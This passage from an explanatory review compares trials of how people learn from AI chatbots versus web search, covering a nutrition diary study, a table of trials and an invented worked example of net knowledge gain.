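The diaries suggest that the gap may have arisen because people searching Google came across pictures of real labels, while ChatGPT described labels in words. One ChatGPT user wrote that the lack of visual examples made the advice harder to apply, and other ChatGPT users looked at packets from their own kitchen or planned to look for labels on Google. The second question with a clear gap compared animal and plant sources of protein. In the ChatGPT group, 21% answered it correctly, compared with 57% of the Google group. Participants had noticed that ChatGPT tended to suggest meat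 unless they told it otherwise.

Mittal and colleagues ran separate tests on nine multiple-choice questions, and neither of these two results would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. They are best treated as a plausible hypothesis about how a chatbot's user can miss something, which future trials could test.

On this account, the ChatGPT users missed information even though nobody told them anything false. Some of it never appeared in the replies, and they passed over some because the chatbot had already turned it into a finished product. In the ChatGPT group, 47% of diary entries mention taking away something like a meal plan or a shopping list, compared with 6% in the Google group. Entries about general principles, such as how much protein people need and why, were more common in the Google group (97% against 66%). One ChatGPT user asked about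 the balance of nutrients in a meal and got a meal plan, followed by the offer of a shopping list. That is a good answer for someone who wants dinner, but it leaves out what a person would need to pass a nutrition test or choose food in a supermarket later.

The Google group also described verifying what they had read, usually on a second website, in 22% of their entries, compared with 7% in the ChatGPT group. They mentioned judging a source's credibility 43 times, while the ChatGPT group never mentioned it. The researchers do not claim that these habits caused the difference in scores.

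### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each trial measures. Some of the trials estimate the total in the formula for net knowledge gain, while others measure only a part of it or something else:

| Trial | Assistant | Compared with | Tested | Relation to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral | Search, and topics not researched | At once | Total gain, as a change in belief |
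| Ash and colleagues | GPT-4o mini with the voter guide | Voter guide | With the tool open, and after six days | Total gain |
| Karell and colleagues | GPT-4o summaries | Blog post, Wikipedia | At once | How much true information people take in, with *a* close to 1 |
| Melumad and Yun | Chatbot summaries | Web links | Same session | Outside it: depth and quality of advice |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | GPT-5 mini | Search | At once | Outside it: number of arguments, and reasoning |
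| *Learning by Chatting?* | ChatGPT | Google without AI | After eight days | Total gain, including practical skills |

The choice of baseline also matters, because people may get more questions right with an assistant than from memory but fewer than they would with a web search. Two methods can also produce almost the same net gain with different numbers of errors corrected and right answers given up. Suppose someone would get 500 of 1,000 questions right from memory. A chatbot is right 90% of the time, and they adopt its answer in 90% of disagreements. They correct 405 errors and give up 45 right answers, for a net gain of 360. A web search would lead them to the right answer 95% of the time, but they are slower to accept what they find, adopting 80% of the right corrections and 50% of the wrong ones. They would correct 380 errors and give up about 12 right answers, for a net gain of 368.

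In this invented case, the chatbot user picked up more corrections and almost four times as many new mistakes. The two groups in Luettgau and colleagues' trial could differ in this way and still have the same average. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to record what each person believed beforehand, what they read from the chatbot or web page, and what they believed afterwards. The experiments with planted errors record this, so researchers can use them to estimate *r* and *w*, which they can't do with most trials of natural use.

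*Learning by Chatting?* complicates the formula, which assumes that users ask the assistant the questions they will later need to answer. In the political trial, people had already rated the statements, so they could look up the ones they were unsure about. In the nutrition trial, they didn't see most of the test until the end. A chatbot that answers every question correctly can still leave users unprepared for questions they didn't think to ask. Search results, with their headlines and unrelated pictures, may be better at showing people what they don't know, but the evidence so far is mostly a few dozen diaries.

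Averages can also hide differences between groups. Karell and colleagues found that AI summaries helped readers regardless of gender, race, income, education or digital skill. But *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, a survey experiment with 922 people in the United States and India, reports that chatbots can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women. Karell and colleagues gave everyone a text containing the answers, whereas the news experiment tested different ways of retrieving news, so what its participants learned also depended on what each system found.

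None of these trials tested a model released in 2026, and several used models from 2024. Newer assistants make fewer errors and usually search the web, which should raise *a*. These improvements may help less with the problems in the nutrition trial, which came from what the replies left out.

Most of the trials also made people use the assistant instead of a search engine, when in practice they can use both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used a more realistic design, in which one group of beginners in a laboratory had language models and the internet for eight weeks, while the other had the internet with every known AI tool blocked. This design measures what access to an assistant adds, whereas the nutrition trial measured the effect of using an assistant instead of a search engine. ChatGPT users in the nutrition trial who wanted to see a real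 label would ordinarily have opened Google.

Several of the trials removed AI answers from the search engine, either by blocking them or by asking people to add "-ai" to their searches. This gives a clean comparison between two ways of learning, but search without AI answers is becoming rare. A person who types a question into Google today will often see an AI Overview first, so the practical choice may be between a chatbot's summary and a search engine's.
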